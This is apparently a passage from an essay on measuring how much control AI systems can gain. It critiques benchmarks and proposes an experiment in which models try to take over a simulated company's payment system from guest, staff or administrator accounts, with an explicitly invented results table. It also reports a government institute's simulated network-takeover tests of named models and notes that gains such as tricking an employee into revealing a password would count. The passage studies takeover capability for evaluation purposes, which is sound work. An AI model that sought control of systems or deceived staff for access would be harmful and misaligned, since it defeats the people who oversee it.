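An agent that seeks control usually faces other agents that want different outcomes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out, as METR itself acknowledges, that none of METR's tasks involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes severely. A long time horizon therefore shows that a model can do long tasks when nobody interferes. The Epoch index and the general scales are mostly based on similar tests. Elo ratings do involve opponents, but chess players compete only within the rules of the game.

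Theoretical measures of control, such as empowerment, have the opposite weakness, because nobody can apply them without a full description of the agent's world.

#### A two-way test

An experiment could come closer to measuring control by varying intelligence and access separately. It might use a simulated company whose staff try to stop intruders. The experimenters would instruct each model to take over the company's payment system and keep control of it for a week.

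In the first half, every model would start with the same account, money, software, computing budget and number of copies, and only the model would change. Each model could still have the prompt that suits it best. In the second half, the experimenters would keep one model and change its starting account. If they tested every model with every account, they might get results like these invented ones:

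| | Guest account | Staff account | Administrator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 10% | 70% |
| Middle model | 2% | 30% | 80% |
| Strong model | 4% | 60% | 90% |

Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 3 percentage points with a guest account, 50 with a staff account and 20 with an administrator account. A single figure for how much intelligence adds would therefore be misleading. The weak model with an administrator account also does better than the strong model with a staff account, so at these levels a large difference in access matters more than a large difference in ability.

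The experimenters would test whether intelligence can replace access altogether by giving the guest account to stronger and stronger models. If the success rate rose from 4% towards 90%, intelligence would be making up for the account's limited access. If it stayed near 5%, the company's barriers would be working. Any access a model gained during the test, for example by tricking an employee into revealing an administrator's password, would count as part of its result.

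These percentages can't exceed 100% either, so the test would eventually saturate. The experimenters could avoid this by raising the defenders' budget until the model succeeded in only half its runs, and then reporting that budget. If the defenders needed $1 million a year to hold one model to 50% and $2 million to hold another, "twice as capable" would have a clear meaning, at least for this company and this goal. If no budget were large enough, or a small fixed one stopped every model, that would be direct evidence about how much intelligence can achieve in this setting.

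#### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated corporate network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. Every model attacks the same network, so differences in the results are mostly due to the models.

In the Institute's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. No model before Mythos Preview had completed the network. The change from zero to several successes is informative, but the difference between the two models could easily be chance. If both had a true success rate of 25%, their results over ten attempts would differ by at least one success about four times in five.

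The network is also much easier to attack than a well-defended real one:

- Nobody is defending it. Real security staff could notice an intruder, close its account or disconnect a machine.
- It lacks much of the defensive software that companies use.
- A model loses nothing by setting off alarms, so it can try noisy methods that would get it caught elsewhere.
- A complete route to the goal exists, because the designers put it there. A real network may have no such route from the attacker's starting point.

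These results therefore show how well different models carry out a long attack when nobody resists. The Institute could add the second half of the experiment by starting the same model from a guest, a staff and an administrator account, each with and without human defenders.
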